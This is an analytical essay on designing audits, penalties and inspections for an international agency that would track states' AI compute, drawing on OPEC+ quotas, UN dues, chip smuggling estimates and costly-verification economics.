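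Iraq could threaten to leave OPEC, which was a stronger argument for a higher quota than anything it could say about its wells. According to Astakhova and colleagues, it had warned before the meeting that it might leave if its quota wasn't raised. On 30 November, Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the matter said Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. One of them, a senior Iraqi energy official, said it was leaning towards suspension.

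The oil ministry denied this the same day, calling its position on the assessment "purely technical" and saying there was no dispute with Saudi Arabia (Ya Libnan, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters*, 2026). The most recent account, *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026), dates from 2 December and repeats the denial and the ministry's commitment to the unity of OPEC+. So Iraq remains a member. Anonymous officials say it came close to leaving, while the ministry publicly denies it, as any government in its position probably would.

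The threat was credible because other members had left. Angola quit OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower production target than it had asked for, as Argus notes. The United Arab Emirates left in May 2026, angry about its quotas and planning to increase production sharply.

The audit was not the only cause. The Emirates left before the group had the assessment's results, and talk of an Iraqi exit had begun by June. According to the report carried by Ya Libnan, American officials had also encouraged Iraq's prime minister over the summer to consider leaving, although the ministry says no country put pressure on it. The assessment gave Iraq a specific number to object to and a deadline for objecting, but Iraq might well have demanded a larger quota without it.

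The audit partly succeeded. It produced figures for a group whose members had previously argued mostly from their own estimates, and reports name only Iraq and Kazakhstan as objecting. A government that wants to pump more now has to explain why a particular engineering judgment is wrong. That is an improvement on the 1980s, when members just announced higher numbers, but much is still open to dispute.

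### An auditor for compute

An outside audit of compute would probably shift the dispute in the same way. A state that could no longer choose its own total would dispute the auditor's method and, if that failed, might threaten to leave. How far it could dispute the method would depend on what the agency asked the auditor to measure.

Chips in a data centre are more like sacks of coffee than oil underground, because an inspector can see whether a machine exists and read its serial number. If the agency instead asked how much compute a state could have running within 90 days, it would face all the difficulties of the oil definition, because the answer would depend on forecasts about deliveries, electricity and unfinished buildings. Even a simple count needs a conversion value for each new chip. A state's objection to a value is easier to resist if members agreed on that value before anyone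 knew whose total it would reduce.

Both governments that objected to their oil assessments wanted higher ones, because a higher assessment brought a larger quota and no new burden. If a compute assessment also set fees and inspections, some states would complain that it was too high and others that it was too low. Complaints from both sides would show an auditor only that members want different things, not that the assessment was fair.

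Members might also refuse to accept the same auditor. OPEC+ needed a separate firm for Russia and Venezuela, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to let a company from the other country examine its largest data centres. If different firms audited two states, a difference between their totals might come from the hardware or from the auditors. The agency could ask both firms to assess a few of the same sites in a third country and publish any differences between their results.

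Delays in settling disputes would do more harm with compute than with oil. A country's oil capacity rarely changes much in six months, so OPEC+ can manage with last year's quotas. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a stock of chips grows by almost 60% in six months. If the old figure applied during a dispute, a state that wanted to limit its fees could save money by objecting. The agency could use the auditor's figure at once and correct fees and votes later if the state won its case. OPEC+ sent dissatisfied members back to the same consultants. The agency could instead follow the coffee agreement, under which a dispute could go to a panel of experts chosen by exporters and importers, and the council had to rule within six months.

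None of this prevents a state from leaving. The coffee agreement dealt with that problem better than OPEC+ can, because exporters needed the importing members' markets. While quotas were in effect, importing members had to limit what they bought from each country that had belonged to the previous agreement and stayed out of the new one. In 1983/84 the limit was 70% of their average purchases from that country in earlier years. An oil exporter that leaves OPEC+ can sell as much as it likes, at a price the remaining members are still trying to support.

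A compute agency would be in the stronger position only if the countries that make advanced chips belonged to it and agreed to restrict sales to states that left. A state that imported its chips would then risk its future supply if it left over a disappointing assessment. The threat would matter much less to a state that could make its own chips or already had enough for its purposes.

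## Learning from contested bills: the UN scale of assessments

Coffee and oil exporters wanted large figures because these let them sell more. At the United Nations, a larger figure mostly means higher dues. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of what it pays, and its share of the budget depends mainly on its national income. A government that cared only about its dues would therefore want its economy to look small, and most governments compile their own income statistics.

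### From national income to a percentage

The Committee on Contributions, a group of 18 experts, prepares the scale of assessments, which lists the percentage of the budget each member must pay. The General Assembly adopts a new scale every three years. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) explains the calculation for 2025 to 2027.

The scale starts from gross national income (GNI), what a country's residents earn in a year at home and abroad. UN statisticians convert this to dollars, usually at market exchange rates. They average it over 2020–2022 and over 2017–2022, run the rest of the calculation separately for each period, and average the two results.

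Next, the UN subtracts an eighth of a country's external debt from its income, on the assumption that countries repay their debts over eight years. Countries that the World Bank classes as high-income don't get this deduction. If a country's income per person is then below the world average, it gets a discount equal to 80% of the percentage by which it falls short. Countries above the average pay for these discounts. Finally, every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget and at most 22%, with a lower maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries. Only the United States reaches the 22% ceiling, and other members cover the difference.

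Suppose a country has 50 million people, a national income of $320 billion and an external debt of $160 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that all members' incomes total $100 trillion after the debt adjustment, and that world income averages $12,000 a person.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract an eighth of the debt | $320 billion − $20 billion | $300 billion |
| Take the share of all members' income | $300 billion ÷ $100 trillion | 0.300% |
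| Compare income per person with the average | $6,000 against $12,000 | 50% below |
| Apply the low-income discount | 80% × 50% = 40% off | 0.180% |
| Add a part of the cost of the 22% ceiling | 0.180% × 1.05 | 0.189% |

A member at the minimum rate owed $31,509 to the regular budget in 2024, so a percentage point cost about $31.5 million. The country in the table would owe about $6 million. Peacekeeping bills also start from the scale, but the permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge. China's rate on the scale is 20.004%, but it owes 23.77% of a United Nations assessment for the observer force on the Golan Heights.

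### What a lower figure would save

If the same country reported 10% less income, its bill would fall by about 17%, because its share of world income would be smaller and its discount larger. That would save it about $1 million a year on the regular budget, but its government would have to hide $32 billion of income, and investors, lenders and voters would all see the lower figure.

The averaging also limits what a government gains from a short-lived lie. Income in 2022 counts for a third of the three-year average and a sixth of the six-year one, or about a quarter of the combined result. A government that understated its income by 10% in that year alone would lower its combined average by about 2.5%. It would have to keep up the lie for six years to get the full benefit.

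Averages of this kind suit national income better than compute. Bills for 2025 are based on income up to 2022, which is a reasonable guide to most economies. But if a country's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate, its average stock over 2020–2022 would be only about 3% of its stock in 2025. Countries' shares would still be right if all their stocks grew at the same rate, but a country that had just started buying chips would pay almost nothing.

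For some members, reported income hardly affects what they owe. Bangladesh has 0.46% of world income and would owe about 0.17% after the discount, but the limit for the least developed countries reduces this to 0.01%. As long as it stays on that list, it could report half or twice its income and owe the same. The United States could report about a sixth less income and still owe the maximum rate of 22%. An agency that capped its largest member's fees would likewise remove that member's financial reason to understate its compute, although inspections might give it another reason.

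A country whose income per person is near the world average has much more at stake. Just below the average, the discount shrinks to almost nothing. Just above it, the country has to help pay for everyone else's discount, which adds about 18% to its rate in the 2025–2027 calculation. China's income per person seems to have been above the average in one base period and below it in the other, since its rate rises by only 5% at this step, which could not happen otherwise. Crossing the average probably added about 1.7 percentage points to China's rate, or more than $50 million a year.

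A slightly lower income figure might have spared China this, at least for three years, but the figures the UN used put it above the threshold. The government may not have known exactly where the threshold would be, since it depends on every other country's income in the same years. That uncertainty is useful because a state finds it harder to aim just below a threshold that the agency can calculate only after everyone has reported.

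### Whose statistics count

Members answer an annual questionnaire about their national accounts, but they can't avoid a bill by leaving it blank, because the UN can use other sources. When the Committee met in June 2024, it had income figures for 2022 from 104 members' questionnaires. For 51 others it relied on the IMF or the World Bank, and for two on other official bodies. UN statisticians estimated the remaining 36, usually from official figures for gross domestic product.

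However, the other sources mostly fill gaps, and they aren't fully independent, because the IMF and the World Bank get much of their information from the same governments. An agency could similarly use chip makers' sales records to fill gaps in compute declarations. But if its estimates for missing declarations tended to be low, states with a lot of hardware might prefer not to declare.

Most governments' statistical offices also revise their figures, publishing a provisional estimate, then a revised one and then a final one. The United Nations committee has found that later revisions would have changed some members' rates considerably, but by the time they appear the Assembly has normally fixed the scale for three years. Most revisions are probably innocent, but a government could submit a low provisional figure and correct it once the correction no longer affected its current bill. The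 corrected figure might still count in the next scale.

Some committee members want to recalculate the scale every year to include these revisions. Others object that this would make bills less predictable and require the Assembly to approve a new scale annually. A compute agency could avoid this argument by charging or refunding the difference whenever a state corrected an earlier declaration.

### False data, favourable methods and bargaining

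A member can reduce its bill by submitting false data, by arguing for a method that makes its true income look smaller, or by persuading the Assembly to change the formula for everyone. The public record contains many disputes about methods and formulas, but proven cases of false data are much harder to find.

The Soviet Union's assessment rate rose from about 6% in 1946 to about 15% in the mid-1950s, and Soviet delegates protested. Other governments had reason to distrust Soviet statistics, since Moscow published few of them, but Soviet statisticians also defined national income differently. They counted material production and left out many services, so their total was smaller than a Western one would have been for the same economy. The government also fixed the rouble's official exchange rate, so nobody could confidently convert the total into dollars.

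The formula was changing too. The first scale used incomes from 1938 to 1940, before most of the war damage. Over the same years the Assembly reduced the maximum rate, which applied to the United States, from 39.89% to 33.33%, and other members had to pay the difference. The rise in the Soviet rate therefore can't show how much income Moscow had been hiding, if any.

Exchange rates still cause disputes of this kind. Lebanon kept an official rate of about 1,500 pounds to the dollar for years after its currency collapsed, which made its economy look several times larger than it was. In 2024 it asked for a different rate, and the Committee agreed to one that adjusts for inflation. Lebanon's assessment fell by 39% from the previous scale.

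Iran also appealed and proposed the rate that the UN uses for its own transactions in the country. The Committee accepted that the market rate was misleading but chose the same inflation-adjusted method as for Lebanon, which put Iran's income higher than its proposed rate would have. Iran's assessment rose by 4%. Libya also asked for a review of its exchange rate, but the Committee kept the market rate, and Libya's assessment more than doubled. These governments could all seek a smaller bill by disputing the exchange rate, without inventing an income figure.

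To decide which exchange rates to examine, the Committee looks for countries whose income per person in dollars has grown by less than 0.67 times or more than 1.5 times the world figure. It also checks whether a currency looks much too strong or too weak after inflation. These tests identified seven countries in 2024. After looking at each case, the Committee replaced the market rate for three of them, Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. A compute agency could likewise use a published test to decide which unusual chips need a closer look at their conversion values. States would still argue about the result, but they couldn't so easily choose which chips the agency examined.

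One committee member objected to the territories and populations used for the 2025–2027 figures. Among other changes, he wanted to move Mayotte's income from France to the Comoros and add Kosovo's to Serbia's. He also wanted to use Russia's recent census, which another member pointed out included Crimea. A larger population lowers income per person, so it may increase a country's discount. The other members rejected his proposal, and he dissociated himself from the results. A compute agency would face the same argument about data centres in disputed territory, where accepting a state's declaration might look like accepting its claim to the land.

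### Bargaining over the next scale

Some countries gain much more from the formula than they could plausibly gain by lying about their income. India has about 3.2% of world income but pays 1.1% of the budget, mostly because of the low-income discount. If the Assembly abolished the discount, India would owe roughly $67 million more each year at the 2024 budget. It would save less than $5 million by reporting 10% less income under the present rules.

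Governments therefore put their effort into the formula. Some committee members argue that the discount helps too many countries, since 106 of the 133 that receive it are middle-income. They would prefer a threshold below the world average. If the threshold were the World Bank's limit for low-income countries, the discount would move only about 0.13% of the budget from poorer to richer members, instead of about 8.5%. Others reply that the world average is a reasonable test of whether a country is poor, and that developing countries' rates have already risen a good deal.

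The Assembly kept the existing formula for 2025 to 2027. It adopted the scale in December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). In June 2025, the Committee again reviewed all parts of the formula and decided to return to them the following year, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* summary. It also put off the question of how far any reform should go.

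Member states are already far apart on the next scale, which covers 2028 to 2030. In October 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), which speaks for developing countries and China, called the main elements of the formula, including the low-income discount, "not negotiable". It wants the Assembly to review the 22% ceiling, which it describes as a political compromise that has benefited only one member. Some members of the Committee have been studying a limit on how far any country's rate may exceed its share of world income. Most countries above the average currently pay about 30% more than that share.

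### Statistical signs of shaded figures

Aid provides better evidence on whether governments adjust their income data, because more money can depend on a single threshold. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose income per person is below a published limit, recently a little over $1,300. A government just above the limit could lose a lot of cheap finance over a small difference in its statistics.

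Researchers can look for this by counting the reported incomes just below and just above such a limit. Suppose 60 annual figures are up to $50 below it and only 30 are up to $50 above it. If a figure that close to the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, a split this uneven would happen about once in 500 tries, so researchers would suspect that somebody had lowered some figures slightly.

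In *Does It Pay to Be Poor?* (2017), Andrew Kerner, Morten Jerven and Alison Beatty looked for underreporting around aid thresholds and found patterns consistent with some underreporting among countries that depend heavily on aid. This is suggestive, but we can't tell from an unusual number of figures below a limit who moved them. The World Bank calculates the final income per person, using its own smoothed exchange rates, and may negotiate with governments about the underlying data. Countries could also stay just below a limit for many years because they are growing slowly, then pass it quickly once growth improves.

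Outdated methods can make an economy look too small without anyone intending it. Ghana updated its national accounts in 2010 and found that its economy was about 60% larger than it had reported. Nigeria's update in 2014 raised its figure by almost 90%. Both countries' earlier figures had missed new industries such as mobile phones. A government that benefits from looking poor has little reason to hurry such an update, so financial incentives may influence even an honest delay. But both governments published the larger figures, and Ghana's counted against it when it applied for cheap loans.

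Prestige can also lead governments to overstate their figures. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate annual growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 2% might be reported as 2.7%. Light may track output more closely in some economies than in others, although he allowed for many such differences.

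UN dues are small compared with either aid or prestige, so the scarcity of proven lies at the UN is only weak evidence that states would be honest with a compute agency. A large state might pay a few million dollars in dues to keep a respectable income figure, but be much less willing to accept inspectors in a military laboratory. Governments also publish their national income for many readers besides the UN. They might prepare a compute declaration for the agency alone, in which case a low figure would not hurt their standing with investors or voters.

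### Why other members object

The percentages on the UN scale have to add up to 100, so if one member's rate falls, other members' rates must rise, even if their incomes haven't changed. Suppose China hid enough income to reduce its rate by two percentage points. The United States would still pay 22%, so the extra cost would fall on the other members, which together pay 58%, and their bills would rise by about 3.4%. Japan would owe about $7.5 million more a year and Germany about $6 million. Kenya would owe about $40,000 more, which would barely cover the cost of an investigation.

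Members with large uncapped bills therefore have a clear reason to question one another's figures. The United States is probably better than any other member at estimating foreign economies, but it has much less reason to question their figures because its own rate is at the ceiling. If a compute agency capped its largest member's fee, the member best able to check other declarations might likewise have less reason to do so.

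If a compute agency allocates both votes and a fixed budget in proportion to declared compute, a state that hides chips raises its rivals' vote shares as well as their bills. In the earlier example, Large has 60 units, Medium 30 and Small 10. If Large declares only 50, Small's share of both the votes and the budget rises from 10% to about 11.1%. With a budget of 900, Small pays 10 more. If it values each percentage point of the votes at 10, the extra votes are worth about 11 to it, so it has no reason to complain.

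If inspections were charged per declared unit, Small would have even less reason to object. Large would have fewer inspections, but Small would have no more than before and would still gain votes. An agency therefore can't assume that rivals will expose hidden compute just because shares sum to 100%. As with coffee stocks, rivals would have a stronger reason to expose inflated figures, unless they welcomed their own lower bills.

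### Losing a vote over unpaid dues

Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, however large its bill, but it can lose that vote by not paying. Under Article 19 of the United Nations Charter, this happens when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if the reasons for not paying were beyond its control.

In June 2024 Afghanistan and Venezuela had no vote under this rule. The Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe, and Somalia had also passed the limit, but the Assembly was letting them vote, as it had done every year for more than two decades. Somalia had begun to clear its debt and paid almost $700,000 in May 2024, over four times what its payment plan required. A member can regain its vote by paying enough to bring its debt below the two-year limit. Afghanistan owed $901,259 but needed to pay only $227,905.

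The limit lets a large payer owe a lot before it loses its vote. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN's controller warned in July that the United States would end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more. The UN expected to run out of cash for its regular budget by September. According to IANS's *India urges all members to pay UN dues on time* (2026), Washington then paid part of its dues, and China paid in full, shortly before that month's high-level meeting. Article 19 also has no effect in the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

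Until recently, UN rules made the consequences of arrears even milder. When the UN hadn't spent its whole budget, it had to credit the unspent money to members, including those in arrears, even if it had never received the money. The Assembly agreed in June to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has.

A compute agency could suspend votes much sooner than two years. That would make its fees harder to ignore, but it wouldn't penalise understating, because a state that hides half its chips and pays the resulting bill on time is not in arrears. If the state is short of money, the threat of suspension may even encourage it to declare less, since a smaller bill is easier to pay and the votes it keeps may be worth more to it than the ones it gives up.

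## Checking declarations and setting penalties

An agency can punish a state for hiding chips only if somebody finds them. A state that declares chips it doesn't have is easier to catch, because inspectors can ask to see whatever it has declared. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the difficulties of checking AI agreements. A government can prove that it owns a chip by showing it to inspectors, but it has no simple way to prove that it owns no others.

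### Asking to see the chips

Inspectors can detect fake chips by checking a random sample of the register. If a fraction x of the listed chips don't exist, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all real is (1 − x)ⁿ. In the three-state example, Small had 10 units and wanted to declare about 18, so about 44% of its entries would be fake. Checking five entries would expose it about 95% of the time. If only 5% of the entries were fake, inspectors would need to check 59 for the same chance, whether the fleet had ten thousand chips or a million. The state also has a good reason to cooperate, since chips it can't show won't earn it votes.

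This works only if inspectors can recognise a working chip. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, and reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. These are allegations, and one defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, inspectors should switch on the machines in their sample, run a short calculation and compare the speed with that of a genuine chip. The same test would catch dead chips that a state had kept to get more votes.

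A chip that passes inspection may still belong in another state's total, because the state showing it has borrowed or rented it. Inspectors can detect this by comparing serial numbers across all members' registers and counting every fleet on the same date, but not by examining the hardware. Rules that assign each cluster to a single state then determine which state's claim is wrong.

Double counting can also be an honest mistake. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its researchers forgot to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners, which inflated their estimate of the world's compute by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. Two governments could easily make a similar mistake by each declaring the whole of a shared cluster, and both would gain votes from the same real chips.

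### Following chips from the factory

A state's declarations leave out its hidden chips, so the agency needs records from another source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory in preference to searching for secret data centres. Very few factories make advanced chips. According to treaty notes published by If Anyone Builds It, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry and a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has held each chip.

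The IAEA already does something similar with uranium and plutonium. Each facility submits an itemised list of its material, and the agency compares the list with earlier stocks, recorded changes and inspectors' findings. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests equivalent lists for data-centre hardware. Suppose a state began the year with 100,000 chips, bought 30,000, exported 5,000 and had inspectors certify the destruction of 2,000. It should now have 123,000. If it declares 110,000, it has to explain what happened to the other 13,000, and if it declares 140,000, it has to explain where it got the extra 17,000. Inspectors can therefore use sales records to catch both understatement and overstatement. Krawec rates such lists as hard to introduce soon, because no international body yet has the power to demand them.

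Public information already links most AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however. The data centres that Epoch has located held about 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, but the true figure could be between 30% and 79%.

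Smuggling is the main reason to distrust sales records, since a manufacturer knows its first customer but may not know where the chips went next. One importer, Megaspeed, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked its sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so are. If they have left the country, a registry based on sales would still credit them to that country instead of the one that now has them.

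Public allegations of chip smuggling to China added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate was 660,000, which required guessing what share of the diversion journalists and prosecutors had noticed. It chose about 25%, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. For the same known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

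Researchers who look for individual chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, searched Chinese procurement documents and South-East Asian trade data. It found 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes for $1.7 million. Together these are worth about half a per cent of the $3 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. An agency would have better access, but only in countries that opened their customs records to it.

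### Buildings, power and people

Satellites can find large undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size, the cooling equipment looks too large for the building. At a tenth of that size, it resembles the equipment on the roofs of hospitals and hotels. The limit comes from a single open-source analysis, in which a classifier spotted every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government could deliberately hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

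Missing a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters less for votes and fees than it would if the aim were to stop every dangerous training run, because that was only about 0.05% of the world's total compute at the end of 2025. A state would have to hide a hundred such sites to leave a million units out of its declaration.

Satellite images are much better for finding a data centre than for measuring it. Epoch AI estimates power capacity mainly from cooling equipment and permits, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site with 100 megawatts might therefore appear to have between 71 and 140. Epoch once calculated an implausibly high 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Satellite images can reveal an empty building or a data centre missing from a declaration,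 but they can't show whether a site has 100,000 chips or 90,000.

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use less power at night. In a sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had an average load above 90% of their peak, so a small computing site with its own meter would stand out. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has found hidden loads of about this size by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut electricity theft by over 80%.

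Chips that share a meter with a large business are harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use so much power that 16 chips would not be obvious. If there were 131 hidden groups of chips among these sites, about 2,650 random visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years. If there were only 13, the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year. The US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so even 24,000 isn't absurd for a country as large as the United States. However, Parshall assumes that inspectors always find the chips at a site they visit and that the meter readings are trustworthy. Trusting the readings is reasonable when a government is looking for private sites on its own territory, but an international agency that suspected the government itself would have to rely on utilities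 that the government might control.

Existing international inspections are smaller in scale. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. They worry about recruitment, because arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Recruitment is less of a problem for checking a declaration than for judging what a model can do, since a good hardware technician can count chips.

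Technicians might also report hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as simple and well precedented, but uncertain in effectiveness because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels for reporting secret projects, including anonymous channels. Neither paper gives a detection rate. If 50 people knew about a hidden site and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. In a country where informants face prison, 2% would be far too high. Whistleblowers mostly catch understating, although an employee could equally expose overstating by reporting that a declared hall is empty.

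### How large a penalty has to be

In the three-state example, a burden of 6 per declared unit keeps Large, Medium and Small honest only if the cost of faking is at least 3 and the cost of hiding is at least 2. Suppose both costs consist entirely of penalties. For each false unit:

expected penalty = chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty

The chance of detection is the chance that an inspection, if one takes place, exposes the lie. The percentages below are invented, but they reflect how much harder it is to find a hidden chip than to notice a missing one.

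| Lie | Expected penalty needed | Chance of inspection | Chance of detection | Penalty per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking | 3 | 50% | 90% | 3 ÷ 0.45 = 6.7 |
| Faking | 3 | 10% | 90% | 3 ÷ 0.09 = 33 |
| Hiding | 2 | 50% | 20% | 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 |
| Hiding | 2 | 10% | 20% | 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100 |

At the same inspection rate, the penalty for hiding compute has to be three times the penalty for faking it, even though it needs to produce a smaller expected loss. The highest penalty in the table equals almost 17 years of obligations on the hidden unit.

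Epoch's guess about smuggling suggests more moderate figures. If a government's hidden chips had a 25% chance overall of being discovered, a penalty of 8 per unit would be enough. The penalty would need to be 20 at the low end of Epoch's range and 2.5 at the high end. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so 8 is only a starting point.

Parshall uses a different condition, in which a cheat who is caught also loses the gain from cheating. For a gain of 2 and a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty then has to be 18 instead of 20. The difference is small whenever detection is unlikely.

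What happens after the first discovery matters much more. In Parshall's case of 131 hidden groups, 2,650 random visits a year give each group only about a 1.1% chance of a visit. If the agency penalised only the chips it found, it would need a penalty of about 177 per unit to produce an expected loss of 2 a year. But it has a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years. If that discovery led investigators to all the others, a penalty of a little over 4 per unit would be enough. An agency therefore gains a great deal from the power to demand purchase records and interview staff once it has found one undeclared site.

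### A margin for error

So far the inspectors' figures have been exact. Suppose instead that their estimate of a state's compute can be wrong by up to 10% either way. If Large has 60 units and honestly declares them, inspectors might estimate anything from 54 to 66. To avoid punishing honest states, the agency ignores any difference of up to 10% between the declaration and the estimate.

If the estimates then happen to be exactly right, Large can declare 54 units without risk, because no penalty applies inside the margin. It will do so, since it values lower obligations more than the votes it loses. Medium declares 33 and Small about 11, and the agency has no grounds to penalise any of the three. The total is 98, only 2% below the truth, but Large's vote share has fallen from 60% to about 55%. Large and Small together now have 65 of 98 votes, just short of two-thirds, so Medium gains a veto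 it wouldn't have if everyone were honest.

Random errors in the estimates make it riskier to lie by the full margin, but small lies still carry little risk. Suppose every error between −6 and +6 units is equally likely. If Large hides 6 units, there is a one-in-two chance that the estimate will differ from its declaration by more than the margin. If it hides one unit, the chance is one in twelve.

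The agency should therefore use different margins for different evidence. Serial numbers are nearly exact, so a state has little excuse for declaring a chip it can't show inspectors. Estimates from satellite images need a margin so wide that most false declarations would fall within it, so they are better used to decide where to send inspectors. Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical random error but doesn't reduce any error they share. Two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's compute separately, one from chip shipments and one from the work the chips would have to do, and arrived at 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second analyst warned that both could still be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

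Governments will also disagree about how much error to accept. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered about three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not figures from seismic experts. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

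### Whom to inspect

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) sets out the standard economic model of whom to audit when audits are expensive. An investor funds a project whose profit only the borrower can see, but the investor can pay to audit the accounts. Suppose the borrower owes 40. If it pays, the investor has no reason to audit, because the payment would be the same whether the profit was 50 or 500. If the borrower claims it can't pay, the investor audits and takes whatever is there. A borrower with enough money therefore gains nothing by claiming it can't pay, and the investor pays for audits only in bad years. This is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. Later work, including a 1989 paper by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, showed that auditing such claims at random can work better than always auditing them. If compute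 declarations set only fees, the low ones would be the ones to check.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies the opposite temptation. Someone wants to give a single prize to the candidate who would make the best use of it. Each candidate wants the prize, and only that candidate knows how well they would use it. The giver can check a claim at a cost, but can't charge for the prize.

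Under the best rule, the giver names one favourite and one threshold in advance. If every other candidate's claim, minus the cost of checking it, falls below the threshold, the favourite gets the prize unchecked. Otherwise the giver checks the candidate with the highest claim after subtracting that cost, and awards the prize if the claim is true. Suppose the threshold is 50, a check costs 5, and the favourite claims 62. If the other two claim 70 and 60, the giver checks the one who claimed 70. If they claim 52 and 40, the favourite wins without a check. The other candidates gain nothing by exaggerating, because they can't win without being checked.

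A compute agency that followed this advice literally would inspect Large, which declares the most, even though Large is tempted to hide chips and Small is the state that declares chips it doesn't have. The model also has a single prize, whereas every state gets some votes, and it assumes that a check always reveals the truth.

When a rule tempts states both to overstate and to understate their compute, the size of a declaration is a poor guide to which ones to inspect. The agency can instead compare each declaration with an outside estimate based on sales, customs and power data. If Small declares 18 units and the estimate is 10, inspectors should ask to see a sample of the 18. If Large declares 55 and the estimate is 60, they should look for the missing 5. A state that knows the estimate could declare the same figure, so the agency also needs to search some states at random, including those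 that declare nothing.

Searches for undeclared chips need their own budget. Under the initial schedule of one visit for every 10,000 declared units, a state that hides half its chips gets half as many visits. An agency with no other inspections would therefore inspect a state less closely the more chips it hid.

The agency also cannot wait for states to accuse each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states rarely call for a special inspection of a country with a powerful protector, and propose that unusual readings in the monitoring data should trigger inspections automatically. Automatic inspections would also help here because rivals gain votes when a state hides compute, so they may not want to complain.

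### What a state can lose

Votes are the easiest thing for an agency to take away. When it catches a state faking, it can cancel the fake votes and suspend some real ones. If it suspended one real unit for a year, Small would lose about 9, more than the 6.7 needed to deter faking when inspectors visit half the time.

Suspending voting rights can also deter hiding, even by a state that cares relatively little about one extra vote. Large values its votes at 10 a year per percentage point, or about 600 a year in total. If the other two states are honest, it can gain at most about 20 by hiding chips. Losing all its votes for a year would therefore deter it if it thought the chance of being caught was more than about one in thirty. But if suspension required a majority vote, Large could block it, so suspension would have to follow automatically from the inspectors' finding, just as loss of the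 vote follows automatically from arrears under Article 19 of the UN Charter.

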